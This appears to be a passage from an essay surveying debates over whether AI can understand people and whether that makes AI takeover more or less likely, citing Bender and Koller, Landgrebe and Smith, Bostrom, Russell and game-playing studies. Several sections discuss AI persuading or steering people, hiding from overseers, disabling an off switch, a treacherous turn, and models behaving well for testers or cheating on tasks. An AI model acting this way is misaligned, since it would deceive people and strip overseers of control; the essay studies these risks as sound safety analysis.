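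"Climbing towards NLU" (2020) argues that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, and illustrates this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A brilliant octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies from patterns in the messages. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It can pass as B in small talk, and when A describes building a coconut catapult, it can reply with a compliment. But when a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot give useful advice.

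The obvious reply is that writers choose their words because of what they mean, so text is evidence of their intent. A reader could try to infer that intent, as an observer infers that the woman in the kitchen wants her keys. But the inference requires the probability of the words given the intent, and it is unclear how a learner that knows no meanings could get it. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) answer that much of a word's meaning lies in how its concept relates to other concepts, and that text reveals many of those relations. A reader can learn that a bear is large, fast and dangerous, and that a stick can be sharpened, without having seen either.

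The premise also describes today's chatbots less well than it described the models of 2020, because developers now train many chatbots on pictures as well as text, and use people's ratings of their answers. When Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a 2019 model, it produced useless replies. Current chatbots give sensible advice, and their training data contains far more about bears than two castaways could ever send each other. A defender of the argument can still say that the chatbots are skillfully using other people's understanding.

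In Bender and Koller's story, the octopus knows no meanings, yet A takes it for B until the bear arrives. This is alarming for someone worried about manipulation, because it means that, on Bender and Koller's own assumptions, a system without understanding can impersonate a person as long as nothing too unfamiliar happens. A takeover would be unfamiliar, though, so an AI with the octopus's weakness might fail during one.

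### Minds as complex systems

The most sweeping denial comes from the entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI at least as intelligent as a human, is mathematically impossible. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The only way to engineer an AGI is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
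2. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.

Therefore AGI is impossible.

They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, and say that engineers will never even match the general intelligence of a crow.

In a review of the book, Simon (2023) lists seven features of systems that are "complex" in the special sense used here. Among other things, their parts and boundaries change, they draw on a steady supply of energy, and small initial differences can become large ones later. Past averages are a poor guide to their future behavior. The weather and the stock market are standard examples, and Landgrebe and Smith say that language and social life are complex in the same way. A conversation can take a new turn at any point, so in their view no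 collection of past conversations is an adequate sample for training a machine to hold the next one.

Landgrebe and Smith apply this to takeover. A machine that improved itself beyond human control would at first need people's help, so it would have to communicate with them persuasively. In their view, only an AGI could do that, and AGI is impossible. They agree with Linch that an early takeover would depend on persuasion, but draw the opposite conclusion.

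The third premise needs a proof, but Landgrebe and Smith do not give one. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, compares the premise with the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop, because assuming otherwise leads to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith instead show that known methods fail and cite physicists, such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who thought that better ones would never come. Rapaport points out that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus, yet their descendants invented it.

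The first premise is weaker still. Simon distinguishes copying a particular system from making another of the same type. Forecasters can't predict to the minute when a given hurricane will reach land, but they can simulate storms that behave as hurricanes generally do. An AGI would not have to duplicate any particular person's brain. It might not even have to be as complex as a brain, since the aim is to match human intelligence, not biology.

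Landgrebe and Smith could answer that a machine would still have to cope with a complex world, which would require models that nobody can build. But people have no exact models of the world either. Simon argues that if coping with storms and stock markets requires accurate prediction, humans don't cope, and if rough approximations are enough, computers can use them too. Rapaport adds that a self-driving car only needs to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers, and that a complete model would be too cumbersome to act on.

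The progress of chatbots has also weakened the argument. In Digital Trends' *Why AI will never rule the world*, Landgrebe recalls telling customers that he would not build chatbots "because they won't work". Chatbots now hold long conversations on almost any subject. Landgrebe and Smith (2025) kept the same core argument in their second edition, and one can still argue that machines have not fully mastered language. But the argument against takeover depends on a stronger claim, that machines cannot persuade people well enough to get their help. The model o3 persuaded human players in about half of the hard persuasion games described earlier, which is evidence against that claim.

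Complexity may be a better reason to doubt that AI can be proven safe than to doubt that it can be built. *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous entry in an essay contest, points out that people often build things they don't understand. If intelligent systems have to be complex, and nobody can reliably predict complex systems, then engineers may never be able to prove that an intelligent machine is safe. Simon suspects that neural networks already show several of the seven features during training, and ends the review with "I am still afraid".

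### Why a machine might learn to model people

Refuting all these arguments that machines can't understand people wouldn't show that machines will model people. The main reason to expect language models to do so is that they learn by predicting text, most of which people wrote.

Suppose a model reads a letter to a local newspaper that ends "The new bypass will be a", and the next word is either "disaster" or "blessing". In training, the model pays a penalty of log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. If it knows only that letters are evenly split, it gives each word 0.5 and pays 1 bit every time. Now suppose that it can tell from the rest of the letter which side the writer is on, and gets this right 90% of the time. Giving the likelier word a probability of 0.9, it pays on average

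0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits.

Training therefore favours mechanisms in the model that track the writer's opinions and keep the writer's beliefs separate from the facts. To continue a letter from someone who thinks the earth is flat, a model has to predict what that person would write, even if it is false. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gives the example of a detective story that stops just before the detective names the murderer. Predicting the name would require following the plot.

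A model's understanding of people is not limited by the ability of the writers it learns to predict. Yudkowsky has pointed out that predicting what someone will write can be harder than writing it. To predict a letter, for example, a model has to work out an opinion that the letter writer simply holds.

Critics object that such a simple objective can only produce simple processing, such as joining words that often occur together. Keller and Eisenmann call this a misconception. Evolution also selects for something simple, survival and reproduction, and it has produced animals that defend territory and form friendships. They cite research that examined the internal processing of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, as it named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model first represented Texas and then Austin. Related research found that models pick candidate rhymes before they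 begin a new line of verse. These findings rule out the simplest version of the objection, but they concern capitals and rhymes rather than people. The methods also work on only some prompts, so researchers can't yet use them to find everything that a model represents about its user.

The prediction argument also has a loophole. People who mention hedgerows and traffic noise in their letters may usually oppose bypasses, so a model could predict their views well by counting such words. Whether training then produces something more like attribution depends on how often such shortcuts fail and how much replacing them improves the model's predictions.

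John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has offered a reason to think the replacement would resemble our own concepts. According to his natural abstraction hypothesis, almost any good learner would find many of the concepts humans use, because the world itself makes them useful summaries. A gas contains vast numbers of molecules, but an engineer who knows its temperature and pressure knows nearly everything about it that matters from a distance. A learner with limited memory therefore has good reason to keep those two numbers and discard the details of individual molecules.

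In later work with David Lorell, Wentworth made the idea more exact. Take a person's anger, which affects their face, voice and words. It would be a natural summary of the three if it met two conditions. Once an observer knew how angry the person was, the face would give no further information about the voice or the words:

P(face, voice, words | anger) = P(face | anger) × P(voice | anger) × P(words | anger)

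The observer could work out the anger even if any one of the face, voice or words were missing. Another learner might make the same predictions about all three but explain them with a hidden variable of its own. If that variable also accounts for all the connections between the three, it must contain the information about anger. An alien that learned such a variable could therefore work out our concept of anger from it, even if it had never been angry.

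Real emotions meet these conditions only roughly, and the hypothesis remains a conjecture about how much of human psychology meets them. It is most plausible for mental states that show in many ways. The second condition fails when, for example, an official who is secretly furious keeps a calm face and writes polite emails. This is a serious problem for an AI that has to find out who is only pretending to be loyal.

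A third pressure comes from planning. People own most of what a planner might want to use, and they can approve, delay or stop what it does. An AI that manages a building project will miss its deadlines if it can't foresee what neighbours and inspectors will do. The broader the task, the more it depends on people. Still, this pressure favours any kind of prediction, and crude statistics may be enough. For example, an agent could learn that one permit in five arrives late without modelling what the inspectors think.

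### Steering people without predicting them exactly

Landgrebe and Smith warn that any approximation of a complex system will drift exponentially away from reality. That is an obstacle to forecasting, but someone who can keep watching and correcting does not need to forecast very far ahead.

Imagine a ruler facing unrest in a city. Left alone, the unrest grows by 50% a week, but the ruler's poor model puts the growth at 20%. Each week the ruler measures the unrest, d, and takes measures strong enough to cancel what the model expects, 1.2d. What remains a week later is

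1.5d − 1.2d = 0.3d.

After two weeks the unrest has fallen to less than a tenth of its original level, although the model is badly wrong. Unopposed, the unrest would have grown about 58-fold in ten weeks. If the ruler checks only every four weeks, however, the unrest grows to 1.5⁴, or about 5.1 times its starting level, while the ruler prepares for 1.2⁴, or about 2.1 times. Even with the ruler's response, the unrest then roughly triples from one check to the next. The ruler therefore needs frequent feedback to keep control with this model.

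Human rulers have also made people easier to predict. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott describes how governments imposed permanent surnames, standard measures and land registers so that officials could count and tax people they did not know. Soviet planners misunderstood how farming worked, and Scott argues that the collective farms they forced peasants onto failed badly as agriculture. He argues that collectivization still subjugated the peasants and gave the state control over the countryside and its grain.

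Fraudsters can succeed with even less understanding of their victims. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, asked in 2012 why so many email fraudsters say they are from Nigeria, when most people have heard of that scam. He argued that an implausible story saves the fraudster effort because only the most gullible recipients reply, so the fraudster doesn't need to work out who they are.

Control through feedback has limits. A ruler needs to observe people often and be strong enough to push back, and an AI that is still hiding from its overseers has neither advantage. Some mistakes may also be impossible to correct, as when a swindler unknowingly approaches a police officer. Feedback therefore suits an AI that already holds power better than one planning a single decisive move. Such a move depends more on accurate prediction, so the complexity of human societies gives people some protection.

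### From imitating people to using knowledge against them

A language model that can write like a con artist has learned something about deception, but it may not be able to deceive anyone, just as an actor can play a surgeon convincingly without knowing how to operate. Much of the writing about manipulation in a model's training data is fiction, in which the author decides whether the victim is fooled. A model could learn from it how writers depict persuasion and still be wrong about what works on real people.

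Imitating what someone does with words, though, is closer to actually doing it than imitating surgery is. A model that imitates a skilled swindler's emails closely enough will deceive people as the swindler does, even if it has no aim of its own. Imitation could make an AI about as good at deception as the people in its examples. To do better, or to deceive someone unlike any victim in the examples, it would have to adapt what it knows to a particular person and purpose.

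A model doesn't always use the information it contains. In their survey, Keller and Eisenmann describe an experiment in which researchers recorded activity inside a small language model as it read true and false statements. A simple classifier could use that activity to tell true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. They say a model may represent whether a statement is true in its early and middle layers and still give a wrong answer, because later layers lose or override that information. The same could happen to information about what a user believes.

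Training can narrow that gap. When developers reward a model for results that depend on people, they reinforce any use of knowledge about people that helps it succeed. The persuasion games hint at how far this had gone by 2025. o3 did far better against the simple bot once the experimenters showed it what the bot wanted, so it could use knowledge of its target to persuade it, but it was poor at asking for that knowledge.

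## Whether understanding people makes an AI safer or more dangerous

Some sceptics about AI takeover see understanding people as a safety feature, because they think an AI that understood its orders would carry them out sensibly. Some safety researchers have proposed nearly the opposite, an AI that knows as little about people as possible and so cannot manipulate them. It is hard to get both benefits, because an AI would use much the same knowledge to work out what people mean as to deceive them.

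### Orders carried out too literally

Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* updates the old story of the genie who grants wishes badly. It describes the Outcome Pump, a machine that resets time until the future matches the user's request. When the user's mother is trapped in a burning building, the user asks the machine to get her far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. The machine also has a regret button and avoids any future in which someone presses it, but it can still produce a future in which a falling beam kills the user before they reach the button.

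Bostrom calls this kind of failure perverse instantiation, in which an AI meets the stated terms of its goal in a way its designers never intended. The Conversation's *Your essential guide to the rise of the intelligent machines* describes a hypothetical spam filter that becomes very powerful and stops spam by shutting down the internet. An AI whose goal is to raise happiness scores in surveys might execute anyone who reported being unhappy.

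The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), objects that such an AI would have to be a genius at engineering and a fool about ordinary speech. Pinker regards working out what a speaker means in context as part of intelligence. Richard Loosemore made a similar argument in a 2014 paper about an AI that tries to make people happy by putting them on dopamine drips. A machine that was so wrong about happiness, Loosemore argued, would be wrong about many other things and would never become powerful. The reasoning can be set out in three premises:

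1. An AI that could defeat humanity would understand people very well.
2. An AI that understood people very well would know what they meant by their instructions.
3. An AI that knew what people meant by their instructions would do what they meant.

Therefore an AI that could defeat humanity would do what people meant.

The first premise is too strong, since an AI with good enough weapons could win without knowing much about people. The second is plausible and rules out the crudest genie stories. Most of the dispute is about the third.

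### Knowing what people want without wanting it

Rob Bensinger of MIRI rejects the third premise with a slogan: "The genie knows but doesn't care". The standard formula for choosing between plans shows what the slogan means. An agent that follows the formula picks the plan with the highest expected value:

EV(plan) = Σ P(outcome | plan) × V(outcome)

P(outcome | plan) is the agent's estimate of how likely the plan is to lead to that outcome, and V(outcome) is how much the agent values that outcome, given its goal. Σ means the sum over all possible outcomes. A better model of people improves the estimates of P, including predictions of what people will hate, but it doesn't change V unless the designers have built people's wishes into V.

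Suppose the spam filter's goal is to remove as much spam as possible. Filtering messages removes 99% of it, and shutting down the internet removes all of it. The AI knows perfectly well that people would be horrified by a shutdown. If they noticed the plan in time, they would switch the AI off and it would remove nothing. Call the probability of this q. Filtering is then worth 0.99, and the shutdown is worth

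(1 − q) × 1 + q × 0 = 1 − q.

The AI filters messages if q is above 1% and shuts down the internet if q is below that. Its understanding of people makes it behave well only as long as they can stop it.

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) quotes Bensinger's objection to an obvious remedy, making "do what we mean" the goal. He argues that designers have to set the goal while the AI is still too simple to know what the phrase means. The superintelligence it grows into will understand the phrase, but will already have whatever goal the designers managed to write. MIRI's 2017 research agenda compares this to human evolution. People know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but use contraceptives anyway.

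Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, named in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a highly intelligent AI could want only to count the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom allows a few exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wants to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

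David Hume held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, an AI could know every truth about human welfare and have no motive to promote it. But Bostrom's thesis does not depend on Hume, because even if some beliefs do motivate, an agent might have desires strong enough to override them. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined someone who cares about all pain except pain on future Tuesdays. Such a person may be irrational, but could still be very good at scheduling painful dental work for Tuesdays.

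The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that people move from this to a claim about which minds are likely, and so exaggerate the chance of a hostile AI. The objection is fair, because developers do not choose goals at random, and none of them is trying to build an AI whose goal is to count grains of sand. The thesis refutes the idea that intelligence guarantees kindness, but people who expect an unkind AI also need an argument about how training will go wrong.

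### Whether a clever machine would improve its goals

Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the case for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligent AI would escape human control is about general intelligence, which covers nearly everything people can think about. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. People can question whether their goals are good, so someone brought up to count grains of sand might decide to stop. A machine with general intelligence should also be able to question its goals. A machine with only instrumental intelligence might not, but it might also be no more dangerous than a chess program, which can beat any human player but has no abilities outside chess.

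Müller and Cannon suspect that an AI could not become superhuman at achieving goals in the wider world without understanding other agents, including how they reflect on ethics. That seems right, but an AI could understand someone's moral reasoning without being persuaded by it, just as a historian can explain why an inquisitor thought it right to burn heretics without agreeing.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that an AI could think about its goals and still keep them. Suppose an AI whose goal is to make paperclips considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its standard is the number of paperclips. Switching would lead to fewer paperclips, so it does not switch. It might switch if a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip in sight unless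 it did, and offered to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips in return, but it would then be changing its goal for the sake of paperclips.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that switched for this reason would have had a final goal like "make paperclips until you find something worthier", rather than simply making paperclips. In his view, people change their goals more easily partly because they are unsure what their final goals are. He leaves open whether objective moral truths exist that would alter the argument.

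This is a good reply if the AI has one clear goal that governs everything it does, including its reflection. Language models do not obviously have one, since nobody writes a final goal into them. They may be more like people, with a mix of inclinations that reflection could change. That would help Müller and Cannon's argument, but a kind AI could also reason itself out of kindness, as some people have.

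### What language models changed

Most of these arguments are older than ChatGPT. Barnett argues that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, should have made MIRI more optimistic. Barnett accepts that MIRI never doubted a superintelligence would understand human values, and always thought it would be hard to make one care about them. But MIRI's researchers also described the separate difficulty of writing down a function that ranks outcomes roughly as people would. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI used the scene from Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go.

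GPT-4 would not have made the broom's mistake, because it usually did what its users intended, even when they worded their requests loosely. It also gave sensible answers about whether an outcome was good or bad. Barnett thinks a model like this comes close to the function that MIRI said was so hard to write. Anyone can read its judgements, whereas a superintelligence might understand human values but keep quiet or lie about them. Because GPT-4 arrived long before superintelligence, developers can use its understanding while they are still deciding what to build.

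Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people will approve of. He said the complexity of human wishes matters because developers have to get them into the AI's preferences, and complicated wishes are harder to put there than simple ones. Another critic pointed out that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it would make a superintelligence safe. Barnett's defenders answered that a stranger on the phone would be slow and lack context, while a language model could be part of the AI and assess each decision as the AI made it.

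A judge as good as an average person might still fail if a powerful planner relied on it. Suppose the planner considers 10 million plans. One is truly excellent, and 100 are terrible, but the judge rates them excellent too. The judge is wrong only once in 100,000 plans, so a person who tried it on a few dozen would find it almost perfect. But if the planner picks at random among the top-rated plans, it has a 100 in 101 chance of picking a terrible one.

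Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, is more hopeful about learned values. Yudkowsky argued that human values are fragile, because leaving out one, such as our dislike of boredom, could produce a worthless future in which the same perfect moment repeats forever. Grace compares leaving out a value to leaving the nose off a face. A child drawing from memory might do that, but programs that learn from photographs almost never do. If an AI learned values as well as these programs learn faces, it might act on a person's values better than that person does.

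But generating typical faces is different from searching for the most face-like image possible. When Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) searched for the images that image classifiers would score highest, they found patterns that meant nothing to people but that the classifiers labelled as familiar objects with over 99% confidence. Grace's comparison is therefore encouraging about AIs that imitate decent human behaviour, but less so about AIs that search hard for whatever scores best.

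Some of Barnett's readers asked how Yudkowsky could know that GPT-4 merely predicted human preferences and did not share them. Another reader thought current models do care about our preferences, but doubted that they would still do so in unfamiliar situations or once they became much more powerful. Good behaviour today cannot settle this. It is only weak evidence against Bostrom's treacherous turn, which also predicts that AIs will behave well while they are weak. It is much stronger evidence against the literal-minded broom, because an AI that took instructions too literally would misbehave from the start. Literal-mindedness also makes it hard to explain why agents cheated on tasks in the summer of 2026, since models of that year are generally good at understanding what a task is for.

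### Whether an AI would want power

In what is known as the gorilla problem, the computer scientist Stuart Russell compares humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose survival now depends on a cleverer species. He remarks in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* that if gorillas had accidentally created humans, they would probably regret it.

Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* argues that humans dominate other species because natural selection made us competitive, and that AI has a different origin. It compares AI to domestic animals. Breeders have selected against aggression in dogs for thousands of years by deciding which ones reproduce. Developers likewise decide which models to train and release, and customers want friendly ones. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, objects that competition between companies and armies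 is itself a kind of natural selection. The essay responds that humans are still doing the selecting.

Part of this argument is again the orthogonality thesis, which says that intelligence does not bring any particular goal with it, including the goal of domination. Bostrom accepts this premise but reaches a more worrying conclusion by adding a second thesis, instrumental convergence. Some things are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's examples are survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Russell's example is a robot whose only purpose is to fetch coffee. It cannot do that if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch even though it has no instinct for self-preservation.

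Even a modest goal can lead an AI to seek resources. An AI that had to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using resources to recount them, since each recount would make it slightly more certain that there were 32. Such an AI could endanger people without wanting to dominate them. Similarly, much of the harm humans have done to gorillas has come from clearing forests for farmland.

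The dog comparison also has a weakness, which the essay acknowledges by quoting Charles Darwin's remark that breeders can select only for "external and visible characters". Developers can see what a model does in tests, but they have only limited means of seeing why. Unlike a dog, which doesn't understand breeding, a model may work out what its testers are looking for and behave well for that reason, in which case developers will select for that too.

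Grace gives a better reason to doubt that AIs will seek power. Instrumental convergence applies most clearly to an agent that consistently takes every opportunity to advance its goal, and useful machines need not be like that. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C but does nothing to gain control of its electricity supply. Systems between a thermostat and a perfect maximiser could tidy houses or run shops competently without ever looking for strange new ways to succeed. Grace thinks customers would often prefer such systems, just as employers often prefer people who follow the rules to people who pursue the company's success by unforeseen means. How far this protects us depends on how much developers gain by making agents more relentless.

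Russell's own solution is to build machines that are unsure what people want and have to learn it by watching them. Suppose a robot has a plan that it thinks has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Going ahead regardless is worth, on average,

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.

If the robot leaves its off switch alone, and the owner uses it only to stop bad plans, the average is

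0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

So the robot does better by letting the owner overrule it. But suppose it studies its owner until it is certain that the plan is worth 10, and the owner mistakenly stops one good plan in ten. Leaving the switch alone is now worth 9 on average, and disabling it is worth 10. The more confident the robot becomes in its model of the owner, the less reason it has to defer. That does little harm if the model is right, but the robot would reason the same way if it were certain and wrong. Russell expects that machines may never become completely certain, and the proposal depends on their staying unsure enough to defer.

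### Keeping an AI ignorant of people

If a human model can go wrong in so many ways, it might be better not to give the AI one. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes Yudkowsky's version of this idea, an AI whose designers prevent it from modelling minds beyond a limited, approved level of detail. The name refers to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who studied behaviour without discussing mental processes. The genie could be brilliant with materials and machines, and might invent something important enough to change humanity's prospects. But it would know too little about its programmers to manipulate them. It would also be unlikely to simulate people in enough detail for the simulations to suffer.

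Kumar and Garrabrant, in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), make a fuller case for keeping an AI ignorant of people. Suppose an AI designs a transport system for a new city, and experts approve of the plan. If the AI knows nothing about people, it can hardly have tailored the plan to impress the experts, so their approval is good evidence that the plan works. But if it has a detailed model of what people approve of, the plan may look good only because the AI knows what the experts look for. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who practises on past exam papers, whose marks go up but become a less and less reliable measure of how well the student knows the subject.

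Bayes' rule shows how large the difference could be. Say that 20% of the designs an AI might produce are good, and that good designs impress the experts 90% of the time. If bad designs impress them only 10% of the time, the probability that an impressive design is good is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69.

If the AI knows how to make 80% of its bad designs impress the experts, the probability falls to about 0.22. But an AI that understood passengers might also produce more good designs. If 60% of its designs were good, the probability would be about 0.63, nearly as high as for the ignorant AI, and the city would be more likely to get a good system. Keeping an AI ignorant of people therefore makes the most sense when knowing about them would do little to improve its work.

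Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about programming errors. Suppose a bug reverses the sign of an AI's goal, so that it pursues the opposite of what its designers intended. An AI for solving puzzles would become useless, while an AI with a detailed model of human preferences would pursue what people most dislike. Something like this happened on a small scale at OpenAI, where Ziegler and colleagues (2019) were training a language model on human ratings when a bug flipped the sign of the reward. The raters had instructions to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, and the model soon produced nothing else. A good human model also creates a risk of extortion, since an outsider could threaten what people value to get concessions from an AI that cares about it.

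An AI's ignorance of people could protect them from subjugation, at least where the AI would depend on their cooperation. It would do much less to stop the AI from destroying them with weapons or through indifference.

### What ignorance would cost

An AI without a model of humans would have the Outcome Pump's problem. It could not work out what people meant, so users would have to state every task completely, and Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that explicit instructions nearly always leave out something people care about. It also could not learn human values by observing people's choices, as Russell proposes. People might still use it to prove theorems or design tiny machines, but it is unclear how this would lead to a good future, since whoever controlled the AI might misuse its inventions.

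It is also hard to keep the genie ignorant of people. Even a transport problem contains information about them, such as when they travel and how far they will walk. The genie would need to detect reliably when it was modelling a person or anything that people had influenced, which includes most of what happens in a city. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, commented on Arbital that the idea was too improbable to be worth much thought yet. He said he would be shocked if developers gave up so much usefulness for safety. He also thought that if an AI was safe only until it started to think about people, something was deeply wrong with it and would probably cause trouble in some other way.

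Kumar and Garrabrant thought developers should decide early whether an AI will model people, because modeling them only partly would combine the disadvantages of both approaches. They suggested training AIs in computer-generated worlds, where there would be less to learn about humans. The industry has since instead built language models, which learn from human writing and ratings. Some powerful systems still learn little about people. DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins from biological data, but it could not run a laboratory.

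Removing selected material from the training data is a more modest approach, and it can work for a narrow subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological weapons and trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The models did no worse at unrelated tasks, and up to 10,000 steps of further training on the removed kind of text largely failed to restore the knowledge. But the models could still use the information if someone supplied it in the prompt.

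Knowledge about people would be much harder to filter out of training data than knowledge about biological weapons, which is concentrated in relatively few documents. A cookery column, a court judgment and a complaint about a bypass all reveal something about what people believe and want, so a developer who removed everything of that kind would have little text left to train on. Even then, an agent that read its users' email would soon begin to learn about them. Developers could more realistically remove particular kinds of text, such as manuals on manipulation or descriptions of how they test and monitor their models. A model trained without these would still understand people, but it would know less about how to get past the people overseeing it.

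## Games against people, with and without a model of the opponent

Keeping an AI ignorant of people protects them only in contests that the AI would lose without knowledge of people. Games can help identify those contests, because researchers can have people play with two programs, one that learns from human play and one that has never seen any. The results depend heavily on whether the players need one another's help.

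### Winning without knowing the opponent

In some two-player games, whatever one player wins the other loses. A player in such a game can secure a minimum result while knowing nothing about the opponent. The method relies on a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by switching alone. Let u(x, y) be the first player's average winnings when the first player uses strategy x and the second uses y, and let x* and y* be an equilibrium. The second player can't gain by abandoning y*. Since any gain would come at the first player's expense, the first player can't be worse off if the second does so:

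u(x*, y) ≥ u(x*, y*) for every strategy y.

Game theorists call the right-hand side the value of the game. A player who sticks to x* will average at least that much against any human or machine opponent, skilled or not. If the rules favour neither side, the value is zero.

In rock-paper-scissors, count a win as +1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1. The equilibrium strategy is to choose each move at random a third of the time. Whatever the opponent plays, one of the three moves wins, one ties and one loses, so the average is

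1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × (−1) = 0.

Nobody can beat this player in the long run, but this player can't beat anybody either. Now suppose the opponent plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. Someone who knows this can play paper every time and earn

1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/4 × (−1) = +0.25 a round.

Knowing the opponent therefore gains a player a quarter of a point a round. But it takes about 30 rounds for that many rocks to stand out from chance, and an opponent who notices the run of paper can switch to scissors and win every time. In more complicated games, a player can often win without taking this risk, because many blunders lose points even against an equilibrium strategy that isn't designed to exploit them.

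With three or more players, the guarantee no longer holds. Brown and Sandholm (2019) illustrate this with lemonade sellers who each choose a spot on a ring and want to be as far as possible from the others. Three sellers could stand at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock, or equally well at 1, 5 and 9. If one seller follows the first arrangement and goes to 12, while another follows the second and goes to 1, they end up side by side even though each has followed an equilibrium.

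Brown and Sandholm built Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em poker, without using records of human play. Pluribus began by betting at random against copies of itself. After each simulated hand, it calculated how much better its other options would have done and chose the better ones more often from then on. This process, known as self-play, took eight days on one server, which would have cost about $144 to rent. Pluribus refined the resulting strategy by searching ahead during real games.

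Thirteen professionals, each of whom had won more than $1 million at poker, took turns playing against Pluribus in groups of five, for 10,000 hands over 12 days. They could recognise each player by an alias and study that player's habits, while Pluribus did not study theirs. After a statistical correction for luck, Pluribus won an average of 4.8 big blinds (compulsory opening bets) per 100 hands, a very high rate against such opponents. The standard error was 2.5, so Pluribus was very probably the stronger player, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

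Pluribus bluffed using calculation rather than psychology. If it bet only when it held the best cards, its opponents would learn to fold whenever it bet. So before each decision it worked out what it would do with every hand it might be holding, and balanced those choices to stay unpredictable. This calculation models an opponent as any observer who could draw inferences from its bets, not as a human in particular.

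### Partners who do not play like machines

Another player's mistake can help a program in a competitive game but hurt it in a cooperative one. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example of each. In the competitive game, the program chooses a move that should earn it at least 3 points, and its opponent's mistake raises this to 7. In the cooperative game, it tries for 8 points by relying on its partner to make the best move, and the partner's mistake leaves them both with 1.

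One study compared three AI agents in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen and serve as much onion soup as they can before time runs out. The first agent had trained with copies of itself, the second with a varied population of agents, and the third with a human model, a program that learned to imitate people from about eight recorded games between them in each kitchen. Sixty people recruited online each played in five kitchens with one of the agents. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than both of the others in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant.

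The other agents adapted poorly to their human partners. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only one, and stood waiting beside it while its partner filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents trained without human data expected everyone to walk in a particular direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. The agent trained with the human model used either pot and often followed the route its partner chose.

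Carroll and colleagues could not rule out that training with an erratic imitation of people simply prepared the third agent for a wider range of situations. They think this unlikely, because training with a varied population should have had the same benefit and did not. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared imitation models of this kind with the original human games in three of the kitchens, and found that the models did not cover the full range of what people did. Even an imperfect model of people therefore seems to have been better than none.

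The advantage of having a model of people was smaller with real people than with simulated ones. Carroll and colleagues suggest this was because people adapt. Some players worked out which way the self-play agent kept walking and stayed out of its way. An agent that doesn't adapt can therefore manage without a model of people if the people around it learn to predict what it will do.

### Choosing and keeping allies

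The board game Diplomacy combines competition, as in poker, with cooperation, as in the shared kitchen. Seven players, each controlling a European power on the eve of the First World War, compete for 34 "supply centres". They negotiate in private and then all reveal their moves at once. A unit can support another player's attack, so winning without allies is almost impossible, but promises are not binding. Researchers also use a version without messages, in which players can signal only through their moves, and a two-player version between France and Austria.

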